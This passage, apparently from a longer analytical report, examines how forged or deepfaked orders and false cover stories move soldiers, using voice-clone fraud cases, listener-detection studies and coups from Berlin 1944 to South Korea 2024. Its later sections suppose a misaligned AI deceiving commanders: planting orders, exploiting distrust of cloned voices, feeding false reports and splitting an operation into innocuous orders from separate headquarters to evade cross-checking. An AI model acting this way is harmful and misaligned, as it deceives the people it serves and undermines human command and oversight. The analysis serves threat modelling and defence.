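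The content of a forged order also exposes it only to someone who knows a fact that contradicts it. Soulier, in bed at the barracks, had not seen Napoleon's letters and had no way of knowing whether the Senate had sat that evening. Officers at the garrison headquarters across the city had the information, and Malet went there last. If Soulier had sent a man to ask Hulin or Doucet before waking the cohort, he would probably have learned the truth before any of his soldiers left the barracks.

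## Synthetic voices and video of commanders and officials

Unlike Colonel Soulier in 1812, an officer who doubts an order today can telephone the sender, and a familiar voice will usually reassure him. Voice cloning weakens that check because software can make a recording, or even hold a conversation, in someone's voice without that person's knowledge.

### What the software needs and produces

A voice-cloning program turns a recording into a numerical description of how a person sounds, and a speech generator then reads typed text in that voice. Other programs convert an impostor's speech into the target's voice as he talks, so he can answer questions. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, says 15 to 20 seconds of audio is enough for a convincing clone, according to eWeek's *Fake Marco Rubio, Real Security Threat*. Any general who gives speeches has published far more than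 that. A company commander may have no recordings online, but an AI system with access to her headquarters' video calls would have hours of her voice.

Live face-replacement software tracks the impostor's face in each frame of a video call and draws the target's face over it with the same expression. It needs pictures of the target and a fast computer, and the illusion tends to break down when the impostor turns sideways or moves a hand across his face.

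Fraudsters can fake a video meeting with prerecorded footage. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Police said the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance, so the employee had little chance to talk to anyone in it.

Alex Quilici, head of the phone company YouMail, pointed out in TechNadu's *AI Impersonation of Marco Rubio via Signal* that in 2025 it was still easier to make short cloned messages than to keep up a long conversation. But *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) notes that 404 Media was already investigating scams that used real-time fake voice and video that same year.

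### Fake broadcasts to soldiers

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. In it, a figure resembling President Volodymyr Zelensky stood at a lectern and told Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. A surrender message also ran on the channel's live news ticker, and the video spread on social media. There is no report that any unit surrendered because of it.

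The fake video of Zelensky was poorly made. The head looked too big for the body, which barely moved, and the voice was deeper than his. Ukraine's government had also warned two weeks earlier that Russia might fake a surrender, and Zelensky denied the fake in a video the same day it appeared. Better software would have fixed the head and the voice, but soldiers would still have heard the warning and the denial. Their own officers had also received no order to surrender.

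In June 2023 hackers broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin on stations in Russian regions near Ukraine. It announced martial law and a general mobilisation and told residents to evacuate. The Kremlin quickly called it a hack. That November, fake videos showed Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, calling for a revolt against Zelensky. Ukrainian officials exposed them, and no revolt followed.

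A fake broadcast also reaches the person it imitates, who can deny it within hours. An impostor who contacts one person privately avoids this risk.

### Private calls and messages

In September 2024, Senator Ben Cardin, chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller pressed Cardin on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin thought the questions were out of character and ended the call.

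In February 2025 fraudsters telephoned some of Italy's richest businesspeople using a clone of the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto. They asked for about a million euros to free Italian journalists supposedly kidnapped in the Middle East, and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. The story was plausible because an Italian journalist had come home from an Iranian prison the month before. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly a million euros, which police later found in a Dutch account and froze.

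That June, someone imitated US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in text and voice messages to three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. According to a State Department cable described in The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*, the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts. A US official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

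Another impostor had posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, earlier in the year. The impostor asked for money and a list of people the president might pardon, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice deepfake of US secretary of state triggers global security alert*. Some recipients reportedly became suspicious when the impostor asked questions about the president whose answers Wiles would have known.

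The FBI warned in May 2025 that people were using texts and cloned voices to impersonate senior US officials, and in December it traced such activity back to 2023. According to Aviatrix, a security company, the impostor opens with a text message, moves the conversation to an encrypted app and builds rapport. Later requests may be for passport photos, money, introductions or a link between the target's account and another device. The impostor then uses the target's contact list to find more victims.

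Losses were larger in 2026. In Singapore, a scammer posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet messaged a businessman on WhatsApp and invited him to a Zoom meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The other participants also appeared to be senior officials, according to Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The meeting was supposedly about the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, and the scammers asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement. He lost more than S$4.9 million, according to SUTD's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026). Cole describes a costlier case from February, in which scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner and a private bank transferred $108 million. In October, scammers in Florida left a resident a voicemail in the cloned voice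 of an Osceola County police officer, part of a wave of calls about fake arrest warrants.

No public report describes a military unit carrying out an order that came from a cloned voice or a faked video. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because an army that was deceived would have reason to keep quiet, and a unit that never discovered the deception would have nothing to report. But cheap cloning software has been available for much of the war between Russia and Ukraine, and if it were easy to move troops this way, at least one case would probably have become public.

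The successful frauds relied on actions that one person, or a few people in an office, could take quickly and in secret. Moving a company of soldiers involves far more people, many of whom could mention it to the real commander.

### How well listeners recognise a clone

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested 604 people online. They used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 speakers. A group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two genuine clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two similar-sounding strangers.

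The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the genuine voices, so they mistook about a third of the genuine voices for fakes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Earlier studies by Kimberly Mai, Nicolas Müller, Kevin Warren and their colleagues found somewhat higher accuracy, but they used less advanced cloning software.

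| Study | Listeners | Material | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and colleagues, 2022 | 472 | 107 speakers, one or two sentences each | 80% |
| Mai and colleagues, 2023 | 529 | One English and one Chinese speaker, up to 11 seconds | About 70% |
| Warren and colleagues, 2024 | Over 1,200 | Samples from existing research collections | 73% |
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 | 300 | 220 speakers, about five seconds on average | 64% |

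In another 2025 experiment, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners could not tell cloned voices from human ones under some conditions, and they showed a consistent bias towards calling clones human. Training may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief practice changed how listeners' brains responded to cloned speech but did not make them more accurate at identifying it.

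These experiments mostly used strangers' voices, and a soldier who has heard her sergeant every day for a year would probably be better at recognizing a fake of that voice. Matthew Groh and colleagues found accuracy of 80% or more for videos of political speeches by well-known speakers, though people did worse with the sound alone. But soldiers know a brigade commander's voice much less well than a sergeant's, and a bad telephone line or a radio would hide many of a clone's flaws. The volunteers were also listening for fakes or comparing voices, unlike an officer who is concentrating on the content of an order.

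Barrington and colleagues ran a follow-up with 30 new listeners, whose median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. They suggest that people keep a suspicious caller talking and ask open-ended questions. The sample was too small to separate the effect of unscripted speech from the effect of longer clips, but the advice is easy to follow. It would also expose callers who sound right but don't know what they should, like the one who posed as Wiles.

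### The NATO planning experiment

The detection company Reality Defender supplied fakes for a NATO experiment in late 2025. Rauschenbach reports in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* that experienced operational planners received verified reports of no imminent threat and a fabricated news video. They repeatedly ignored the reports in favour of the video and ordered military action against a fictional region.

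Rauschenbach runs the company's public sector business, and her article recommends its product. She does not say how many planners took part, how many ordered action, or what the action was. She also mentions no control group that saw the reports without the video. Players in a war game may expect an attack and be eager to respond, so without such a group nobody can tell how much difference the video made.

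It is unclear whether anyone had warned the planners about fakes. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* describes their task as telling trustworthy AI from hostile AI, which would make the failure more alarming, but Rauschenbach does not describe such a task.

NATO's published accounts of the programme do not confirm the result. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) covers the closing week in Istanbul, including its drones, mine clearing and secure communications. NCIA's *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) covers the same week, and another NCIA account (2025) covers the September rehearsals in Portugal. None of the three mentions a deepfake test, but they cover only highlights, so NATO may have left the test out.

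The experiment is therefore a plausible anecdote about how planners behave under time pressure. It also involves a false report rather than a false order, so it resembles the case of the deceived commander.

### Messaging apps and personal phones

The Rubio impostor used Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message, but it does not verify that the sender is the person named. TechSpot reports that the impostor chose the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov", which was not a working email address, according to ASIS International. Matthew Hodgson told eWeek that consumer apps leave governments exposed because they lack identity controls. His company, Element, makes a competing messaging system, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but the Rubio case supports it.

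Stolen access is more dangerous than a false name. If an officer lets an attacker link a device to her account, the attacker can write to her subordinates from it in the middle of a real conversation. This doesn't take advanced AI. Pia Hüsch, quoted in RUSI's *Signal issues scam warning to users after hackers target officials* (2026), called such attempts on officials "fairly basic" phishing, which means tricking people into giving up access.

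Officials also discuss military operations on these apps. In March 2025 Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, created a Signal group to discuss air strikes in Yemen and added a journalist by mistake. None of the senior officials in the group noticed him, and they might not have noticed an impostor with a plausible name either.

Personal phones can help expose a false order. During the Turkish coup attempt, General Dündar's telephone calls helped stop orders that had come through the official message system. A blanket ban on such calls would have removed that safeguard. Armies would do better to let officers use informal calls to question or pause an order, but never to start an operation. A fake call could still delay a real attack under this rule, but it could not start one.

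### Doubt about genuine orders

As fakes become common, people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Shawn Roslin, an executive at the security contractor SOC, warns of it in ExecutiveBiz's *SOC’s Shawn Roslin Highlights Deepfake Risks to National Security*. A soldier might dismiss a real order to withdraw before the enemy closes the road. Ukraine's warning in 2022 protected its troops against a fake surrender, but it would also have made a real ceasefire announcement harder to believe.

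Gabon had an early case of doubt about whether a leader's video was real. President Ali Bongo had been ill and out of sight for months when he appeared in a New Year video address at the end of 2018. He looked so odd that opponents called it a deepfake, though later forensic analysis found no evidence of manipulation. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and failed. Their leader said the address raised doubts about Bongo's fitness for office but did not cite it as a forgery, so the deepfake rumour may have had little to do with the coup attempt.

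Many fakes in Ukraine contain no orders but are meant to weaken soldiers' trust in their commanders. In a video from August 2026, a supposed soldier of the 5th Assault Brigade complained of beatings by his superiors and said he planned to leave his unit without permission. Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation identified the video as AI-generated, according to LB.ua's *У мережі поширили дипфейк від українського військового який нібито планує здійснити СЗЧ* (2026). Sensity AI's *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain* describes similar fakes aimed at civilians as meant to slowly erode confidence in the state and its military command. Sensity sells detection software, and there is little evidence of how much these videos change anyone's mind.

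Doubt about orders also slows units down. An analysis of the war in Ukraine in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Applied Cognitive Effects Newsletter* (2026) describes trust within units as essential because it reduces the friction of constant verification. If every battalion starts checking every call, an enemy has slowed the whole force without fooling anyone. The RAF's false controllers had a similar effect on German pilots once the pilots knew about them.

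A misaligned AI could use soldiers' doubts about cloned voices to protect an order it had already planted. Suppose a brigade commander discovers that one of his companies is guarding a telephone exchange he never told it to guard, and calls to withdraw it. If the company has just received a warning about cloned voices, it may reject his call and keep following the written order, which carries his valid signature. Soldiers therefore need a quick way to confirm that a voice is genuine, as well as the habit of questioning whether it is.

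### Detection software and procedural checks

Software can analyse a suspicious video after the event. In the August case, Ukraine's centre used specialised tools to confirm signs of fakery that its staff could already see and hear, including blurred edges around the face and an unnatural voice. In April it also used such tools on a fake video of marines abandoning their positions. Another sign that the video was fake was that it first appeared on a new TikTok account with no connection to the Ukrainian military, as Інше ТВ's *Рашисти розганяють черговий фейк* (2026) reports.

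Telephone calls leave much less time. Barrington and colleagues write that forensic tools can outperform people but typically work after a call has ended, and that live monitoring would raise privacy problems. Privacy is less of an obstacle on a military network, where the army owns the equipment, but accuracy is a bigger one. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, used fakes that were circulating online and found that the performance of leading open-source detectors fell by roughly half compared with older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic experts. A capable AI could also test its fakes on a commercial detector before using them.

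Even an excellent detector would raise many false alarms, because almost all calls are genuine. Suppose an army has 10,000 calls a day that contain orders, and one of the callers is a voice clone. The table uses Barrington and colleagues' figures for listeners and invented figures for the detector.

| Check | Chance of catching the clone | Genuine calls wrongly suspected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful listening | 61% | About 3,260 |
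| A detector that is right 99% of the time | 99% | About 100 |
| Calling the sender back on an independent line | Close to 100% | Almost none, at the cost of 10,000 more calls |

The detector might still help officers choose which calls to check. With about a hundred alarms a day across a whole army, they could call back every flagged sender. They would still need to call back about any unusual order that raised no alarm, because the detector may miss a good clone.

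Asking a question that only the real person could answer can be as effective as calling them back. In 2024 a Ferrari executive got a call about a confidential acquisition from someone who sounded like his chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Officers could use shared memories in the same way, or agree on a code word in person. An AI that had read their messages might be able to answer a question like the Ferrari executive's, so it is safer to ask about something they have only discussed face to face.

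Armies should therefore rely mainly on procedure to check orders and use detectors as a supplement. Detectors are more useful for screening photographs and video before they enter an intelligence report, where analysts may have hours to examine a file and no sender to call. They should still look for a second source. If the NATO planners had looked for other support for the news video, they would have found that their verified reports contradicted it.

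## Real commanders who lied to troops about the purpose of an order

A commander can mislead his own troops without a cloned voice by giving a real order over the usual channel and lying only about its purpose, so checking his signature or calling him back won't expose the lie. Unlike the Turkish plotters of 2016, who had to capture the chief of staff and use his message system, he already has the authority to give the order.

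The stated reason for an order is a factual claim, for example that an exercise is under way or that terrorists have attacked a building. To check it, a soldier needs information from outside the order, such as a radio broadcast or a look at the building, and a unit in barracks at night may have neither. Soldiers also know that armies hide the purpose of legitimate operations. Allied troops, for example, learned exactly where in Normandy they would land only shortly before landing.

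A commander's cover story has to explain what soldiers can see as they leave, such as the hour, the hurry and the live ammunition. Calling the operation an exercise explains the hour but not always the ammunition. Claiming there is an emergency explains all three, but soldiers then expect to find one when they arrive.

### Berlin, 20 July 1944

The officers who tried to overthrow Hitler used an existing German army plan called Valkyrie. Under the plan, the Replacement Army, which trained recruits inside Germany, would take control of the cities if there was an uprising, for instance by foreign forced labourers. General Friedrich Olbricht and Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg, who worked at its Berlin headquarters, adapted the plan so that the same units would occupy ministries, radio stations and SS offices. After Stauffenberg's bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, the plotters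 announced that Hitler was dead and that a clique of party leaders was trying to seize power.

The plotters forged some orders. General Friedrich Fromm, the head of the Replacement Army, refused to join them, so they locked him up and issued orders in his name. But Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the guard battalion in Berlin, got his orders from his real superior, General Paul von Hase, the city's commandant. By early evening Remer's men had sealed off the government quarter.

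They found no rebellious party leaders there. An officer attached to the battalion, Lieutenant Hans Hagen, became suspicious and went to Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, who was inside the cordon and still had a working telephone. Goebbels sent for Remer and called Hitler, who asked Remer whether he recognised his voice. Remer, who had met Hitler, did. He lifted the cordon and turned his battalion against the plotters, and that night a firing squad from the battalion shot Stauffenberg and Olbricht. Remer became a far-right politician after the war and had reasons to embellish his part, but the call is not in serious doubt.

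### Nigeria, January 1966

Major Chukwuma Nzeogwu was an instructor at the army's training college in Kaduna, the capital of Northern Nigeria. He had been running a night exercise called Damisa, which gave him a reason to have armed soldiers out after dark. On the night of 14–15 January he led some of them to the house of Ahmadu Bello, the region's premier, and they killed him.

In an interview that historians often quote, Nzeogwu said that his men thought they were only going on a night exercise until he told them the plan in the bush. They already had their bullets, he said, and could have shot him if they disagreed. Most of the ordinary soldiers were northerners like the premier, but they followed him.

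Nzeogwu had reason to make his men sound willing. A soldier who objected would also have had to object in the dark, among armed comrades, and could have consulted only the officer who had just lied to him. In Lagos, the army's commander, General Johnson Aguiyi-Ironsi, escaped the plotters and rallied the troops, and the coup collapsed there.

### Spain, 23 February 1981

Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 members of the Civil Guard, Spain's militarised police, into the lower house of parliament during the vote on a new prime minister. He had assembled them in a hurry, and some later said they had expected to deal with an attack by ETA, the Basque separatist group. ETA had killed more than 90 people the year before, so the story was easy to believe.

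The guards found deputies in the middle of a roll call. That should have shown them at once that the cover story was false, but guards still fired into the ceiling and held the deputies overnight.

The plotters told officers of the armoured division near Madrid a different lie, that the king supported the operation and that General Alfonso Armada, his former secretary, would be with him at the palace. The division's commander, General José Juste, telephoned the palace and asked for Armada. An aide replied that Armada was not there and that nobody expected him. Juste then called off the division's deployment.

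Juste's call resembles separate-channel confirmation, but he was checking the reason for the operation. If he had called the officers who brought him the plan, they would have repeated what they had told him. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch had tanks in the streets until the king condemned the coup on television after one in the morning. Tejero surrendered around noon that day.

### Russian soldiers, February 2022

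Russia described the troops it massed around Ukraine as taking part in exercises, and many of the soldiers believed this. Prisoners said so in videos released by Ukraine, but this is weak evidence because prisoners have good reason to claim ignorance. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues, gives better evidence, reporting that tactical units received their orders only hours before crossing the border. Pavel Filatyev, a paratrooper who later fled Russia, told the Guardian it took him weeks to understand that there was no war on Russian territory and that Russia had simply attacked Ukraine.

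The opposing army shot at the soldiers, and in some towns unarmed residents stood in front of their vehicles. Most units kept fighting, but some soldiers surrendered or abandoned their equipment, and a group of national guardsmen from Krasnodar refused to go in and lost their jobs.

### South Korea, 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. He said he was defending the country "from the threat of North Korean communist forces" (Rising and Kim, 2024, *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*) and accused the opposition of sympathising with the North. A decree from the army's chief of staff banned all political activity, including the work of the National Assembly, according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*. The Assembly, where the opposition held a majority, could end martial law by a vote.

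In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judges treated an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection only if it was intended to subvert the constitutional order, and that they found this intent mainly in Yoon's decision to send troops to the Assembly. Trials of his officers have therefore had to examine what each of them thought the orders were for.

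About 1,500 troops took part, with 107 vehicles and 12 helicopters, according to defence ministry data in Korea JoongAng Daily's *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed* (2024). The Special Warfare Command supplied 1,139 of them, including 197 from the 707th Special Mission Group, an elite counterterrorism unit. The troops brought about 10,000 live rounds, which the military said stayed in the vehicles and helicopters. Yoon claimed he had sent no ordinary enlisted soldiers, but the Capital Defense Command alone reported sending at least 61, according to The Asia Business Daily's *61 Soldiers Deployed to National Assembly During Martial Law*.

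#### What the troops heard about North Korea

The most specific claim comes from an opposition lawmaker, Park Sun-won, and is not a court finding. He said members of the 707th received a text message at 8 p.m., two and a half hours before the declaration, putting them on alert for a "serious situation regarding North Korea" (NK News' *ROK army allegedly put on alert for North Korea threat*).

The commander of the 707th, Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, gave a compatible account six days after the declaration. The Korea Times (2024) reported him as saying that his superior, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, had talked increasingly about a possible North Korean provocation in Seoul and had called for a drill on the day of the declaration. The unit had practised flying to an island in the Han River that spring, so another helicopter drill would have seemed ordinary. But Kim is a poor witness. OhmyNews'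 *김현태 전 707단장, 징역 12년에 법정 구속* points out that he called his soldiers victims whom the defence minister had exploited at the time, but began to defend martial law as justified after the ministry dismissed him.

In a related operation in October 2024, the military flew drones to Pyongyang, supposedly in answer to the rubbish-filled balloons that North Korea had been sending south. In June 2026 the district court found that Yoon and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had "used the guise of a military operation" to provoke the North and create grounds for martial law (The Korea Herald's *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 yrs in prison in drone infiltration case*). An appeal court upheld that finding on 4 December and cut Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23. Yoon still calls the flights a legitimate response, and his lawyers plan to appeal to the Supreme Court (The Straits Times' *South Korea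 court reduces Yoon’s jail sentence in North Korea drone case*).

The drone case is therefore the best-established cover story of the affair. Officers could have checked it against the dates, because the flights continued even though North Korea sent no balloons for more than 20 days from 25 October. Senior officers at the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeatedly objected, and the court thought the minister might have ordered more flights if they had not (The Dong-Ilbo's *Court links drone operation to martial law* (2026)).

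#### At the Assembly

The soldiers who reached the Assembly found crowds chanting "Withdraw!" and lawmakers climbing fences instead of North Koreans. A party spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed. Troops of the 707th broke windows to get in, tried to reach the chamber and cut the power. Nobody fired a shot. At about one in the morning, the lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and the troops began to leave within minutes.

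Some officers had slowed the operation before it got that far. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul, refused the helicopters permission three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The refusals delayed them by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had been ordered to bring the lawmakers out, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. The state decorated Cho, but a second team of prosecutors has since charged him with passing the order on to his subordinates.

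Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, said his subordinates told him they could hardly get in, let alone carry out Yoon's order, so he did not repeat it (The Korea Times). Yoon denied ordering anyone to drag lawmakers out, but in September 2026 the court found that he had and that Lee had passed the order down, and it sentenced Lee to 15 years. The judges gave Lee some credit for sending his troops unarmed, but they said there was no violence mainly because officers and soldiers on the spot were passive and citizens resisted (iNews24's *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (2026)). They took the same view of the failed arrests ordered by Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, the counterintelligence commander.

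Another opposition lawmaker, Lee Gi-heon, said that some of the counterintelligence troops sent to the National Election Commission stalled by eating instant noodles in a convenience store, and that one officer turned back at a motorway rest stop (The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024)). His account fits the judges' general description of the troops as passive, but the details come from his press release.

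#### What the courts think the officers knew

Courts have acquitted ten officers who helped carry out the operation, two in August 2026 and eight on 30 October. The table compares some of them with two who went to prison. It draws on The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026), the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, and Newspim's *'계엄 햄버거 회동' 구삼회·방정환 등 군인 8명 전원 무죄*.

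| Officer | What he did | The court's view of what he knew | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence commander | Ordered arrests of politicians | He learned in advance that the purpose was illegal, from Yoon and the minister | 18 years |
| Kim Hyun-tae, 707th commander | Led troops into the Assembly building | He obeyed blindly and ignored soldiers who asked whether the mission was lawful | 12 years |
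| Park Heon-su, head of military investigations | Had investigators prepared for Yeo's command | Prosecutors did not show he knew they were for arresting politicians | Acquitted |
| Kim Jeong-geun, 3rd Brigade commander | Sent troops to two election commission sites | He could have taken the task for guard duty | Acquitted |
| Kim Se-woon, aviation commander | Sent 12 helicopters to fly the 707th to the Assembly | Prosecutors did not show he knew what his passengers would do | Acquitted |
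| Jeong Seong-woo, counterintelligence department head | Sent troops to the election commission, told them to wait outside, then recalled them | He lacked the intent to subvert the constitution | Acquitted |

An acquittal here means that prosecutors failed to prove intent, not that the court found someone had deceived the officer. The judges in October noted that the orders came suddenly, just after the whole military had gone on higher alert, which could suggest a real emergency. They also thought some of the officers could not have been certain that martial law was unlawful when the stated reason was a North Korean threat.

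The special counsel's office objected that anyone could have seen the illegality, and that the judges had considered only the moment each officer received his orders (Segye Ilbo's *'계엄 출동'·'햄버거 회동' 전직 군인 8명 전원 무죄*). Another panel had said in February that people who learn the purpose while taking part can also be liable, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026).

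Park Yong-heul, a lawyer who criticised the acquittals in OhmyNews, argues that colonels and brigadiers train for martial law and should have noticed how abnormal the decree was. The judges accepted that the officers had not read it. Park's best example is Jeong, who visited his command's legal office at 00:34, heard that his orders were unlawful and had left by 00:44 to recall his men. The other officers could presumably have asked a lawyer too.

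Park's criticism is persuasive for the brigade commanders, because the military announced the ban on political activity at 11:28 p.m., about twenty minutes before the 3rd Brigade's first troops set off. The criticism is less persuasive for the helicopter crews, who had a difficult night flight to manage and didn't need to know what their passengers would do.

### Where cover stories hold and where they fail

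In all five cases the cover story was most useful for assembling soldiers and moving them. Remer's battalion sealed off the government quarter, Nzeogwu's men went into the bush with ammunition, and the 707th boarded its helicopters. At that stage the soldiers had seen nothing that contradicted the story, and marching or flying somewhere is harmless in itself.

The stories became weaker once soldiers met civilians or legislators or heard contrary news, but the soldiers did not always stop. Tejero's guards could see that their prisoners were deputies, and they held them all night. It seems to matter more whether soldiers can hear from someone with a better claim to their obedience than the officer in front of them. Remer heard from Hitler, and Juste heard from the king's household. In South Korea, the Assembly's vote gave every hesitant officer a lawful reason to withdraw. Nzeogwu's men were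 alone with him at night and had no higher authority to hear from.

We can't tell from these cases how often cover stories work. Four were attempts to seize power that at least partly failed and led to trials, inquiries or memoirs, whereas a lie that nobody discovered would have left no such record.

Most of the Russian troops in the invasion fought even after learning that they were not on an exercise, which looks like a counterexample. They did so partly because they were under fire, depended on their comrades, and could lose their jobs or their freedom if they refused. But the lie had also concealed the state's own policy, so exposing it left the chain of command intact. Remer discovered that the men behind his orders were acting against the head of state, whereas the Russian soldiers discovered that the head of state wanted the war. Putin announced it on television that morning and gave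 a new justification.

Soldiers who learned that an AI had written their orders would be closer to Remer's position, as long as no human authority then adopted the operation. If a president liked the result and ordered the troops to stay, they would be in the Russians' position.

### A commander who believes the cover story

If an AI deceived a commander, he could pass on its orders without lying to anyone. Remer's case shows how this could work. He was deceived for a few hours and gave his orders sincerely, and hundreds of soldiers carried them out because they had good reason to trust him.

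Some of the warning signs in these cases would be missing if the commander believed the purpose he gave. Colonel Kim held up the helicopters because he could not get a clear answer about their purpose. A brigade commander misled by false reports of saboteurs would have told Kim exactly why he wanted to fly a company to the telephone exchange, and Kim would probably have let the flight through. A sincere commander also has no reason to avoid calls or send away officers who ask questions.

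But a sincere commander is also willing to change his mind. Yeo already knew what the arrests were for, so he pressed on with them when the Assembly was about to vote. The brigade commander wants to protect the exchange from saboteurs, so if a patrol tells him the reports were invented, he will want to know who invented them. He might then turn his brigade against the source, as Remer did. The AI would have to keep feeding him false information for as long as it needed his troops, while he discussed it with his superiors, his neighbours and the police.

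The AI could reduce this risk by choosing a story that soldiers can't easily disprove on arrival. Troops who expect North Korean commandos know that something is wrong when they find members of parliament, but troops sent to deter saboteurs may conclude that they are succeeding if they find nobody. The 3rd Brigade sent 138 soldiers to the election commission's headquarters near Seoul, and 86 of them spent the operation waiting outside, where they could easily have believed that they were on guard duty.

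The same story would not get the soldiers to do much more than stand guard. To get the company to keep lawmakers out of a parliament, the AI would need to give the commander a reason he would still believe after calls from the lawmakers, the courts and his own superiors.

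## Dividing an illegitimate operation into routine orders

An AI that can't persuade one company of soldiers to keep lawmakers out of a parliament could instead divide the operation into smaller tasks for several units. One unit closes a road and another moves some trucks, and no court would object to either order. Together, these tasks isolate the parliament, but that result isn't stated in any of the orders.

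Soldiers and courts mostly judge orders one at a time. A soldier who carried out one routine order in an illegitimate operation would be guilty or not depending on how much he knew about the rest of the operation.

### Six units around a parliament

Suppose an AI wants to isolate a parliament for a day. Six units in the capital each receive an order, with a plausible reason, through their own headquarters.

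| Unit | Order and stated reason | What else it knows | What it could infer alone | Unit it should compare notes with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military police | Close the avenue past the parliament, to keep it clear for a convoy | Which vehicles may pass | Lawmakers will need another route | Transport company |
| Transport company | Leave trucks on the avenue, for an exercise | How many trucks | They will be in somebody's way | Military police |
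| Engineers | Close the bridge behind the parliament, for an inspection | The last inspection was recent | This one may be unnecessary | Military police |
| Infantry company | Guard the telephone exchange against saboteurs | Repair crews need the brigade's approval to enter | If a line fails, it may stay broken for some time | Military police |
| Signals platoon | Guard the television transmitter against cable thieves | Nobody has reported a theft | Headquarters is worried about broadcasts | Infantry company |
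| Reserve battalion | Cancel leave and stay in barracks, for a readiness check | The check has no date | Headquarters expects trouble | Any of the others |

Six units make 15 pairs, and most pairs would learn little by talking to each other. The engineers and the military police would discover that both routes to the parliament are closed, but they might assume the reason is a state visit. The infantry and the signallers would find that they are guarding against different threats, which is odd but not alarming.

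The military police and the transport company are the most likely to notice that something is wrong, because the military police are keeping the avenue clear for a convoy while the transport company fills it with trucks. The military police would have to talk to the infantry company to learn that the parliament is losing both its roads and its communications, and those two units have no ordinary reason to discuss their work.

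The AI could remove the contradictions by giving all six units the same reason, such as a security exercise. But then every unit would know it was part of something larger, and a lieutenant could ask another lieutenant nearby what the other platoon was doing.

A standard operation order would also undermine the scheme, because the American format lists the tasks of every subordinate unit and describes what neighbouring units are doing. Each recipient could therefore see what the others had been told to do. The AI would need to issue short, separate orders, preferably from different headquarters, and so would have to deceive more officers.

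### Need-to-know and the Manhattan Project

Soldiers are used to seeing only their own part of a plan. Under need-to-know rules, people receive secret information only if their work requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. These rules are useful because a captured soldier can't reveal a plan he never saw. But soldiers also learn from them that a missing explanation is normal, and that asking about another unit's orders is a breach of security.

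The largest lawful example is probably the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know everything their job required and nothing more. According to the Nuclear Museum, coloured badges showed how much each employee could be told. Construction workers and junior engineers usually had low clearance, while top scientists generally knew that the goal was a bomb.

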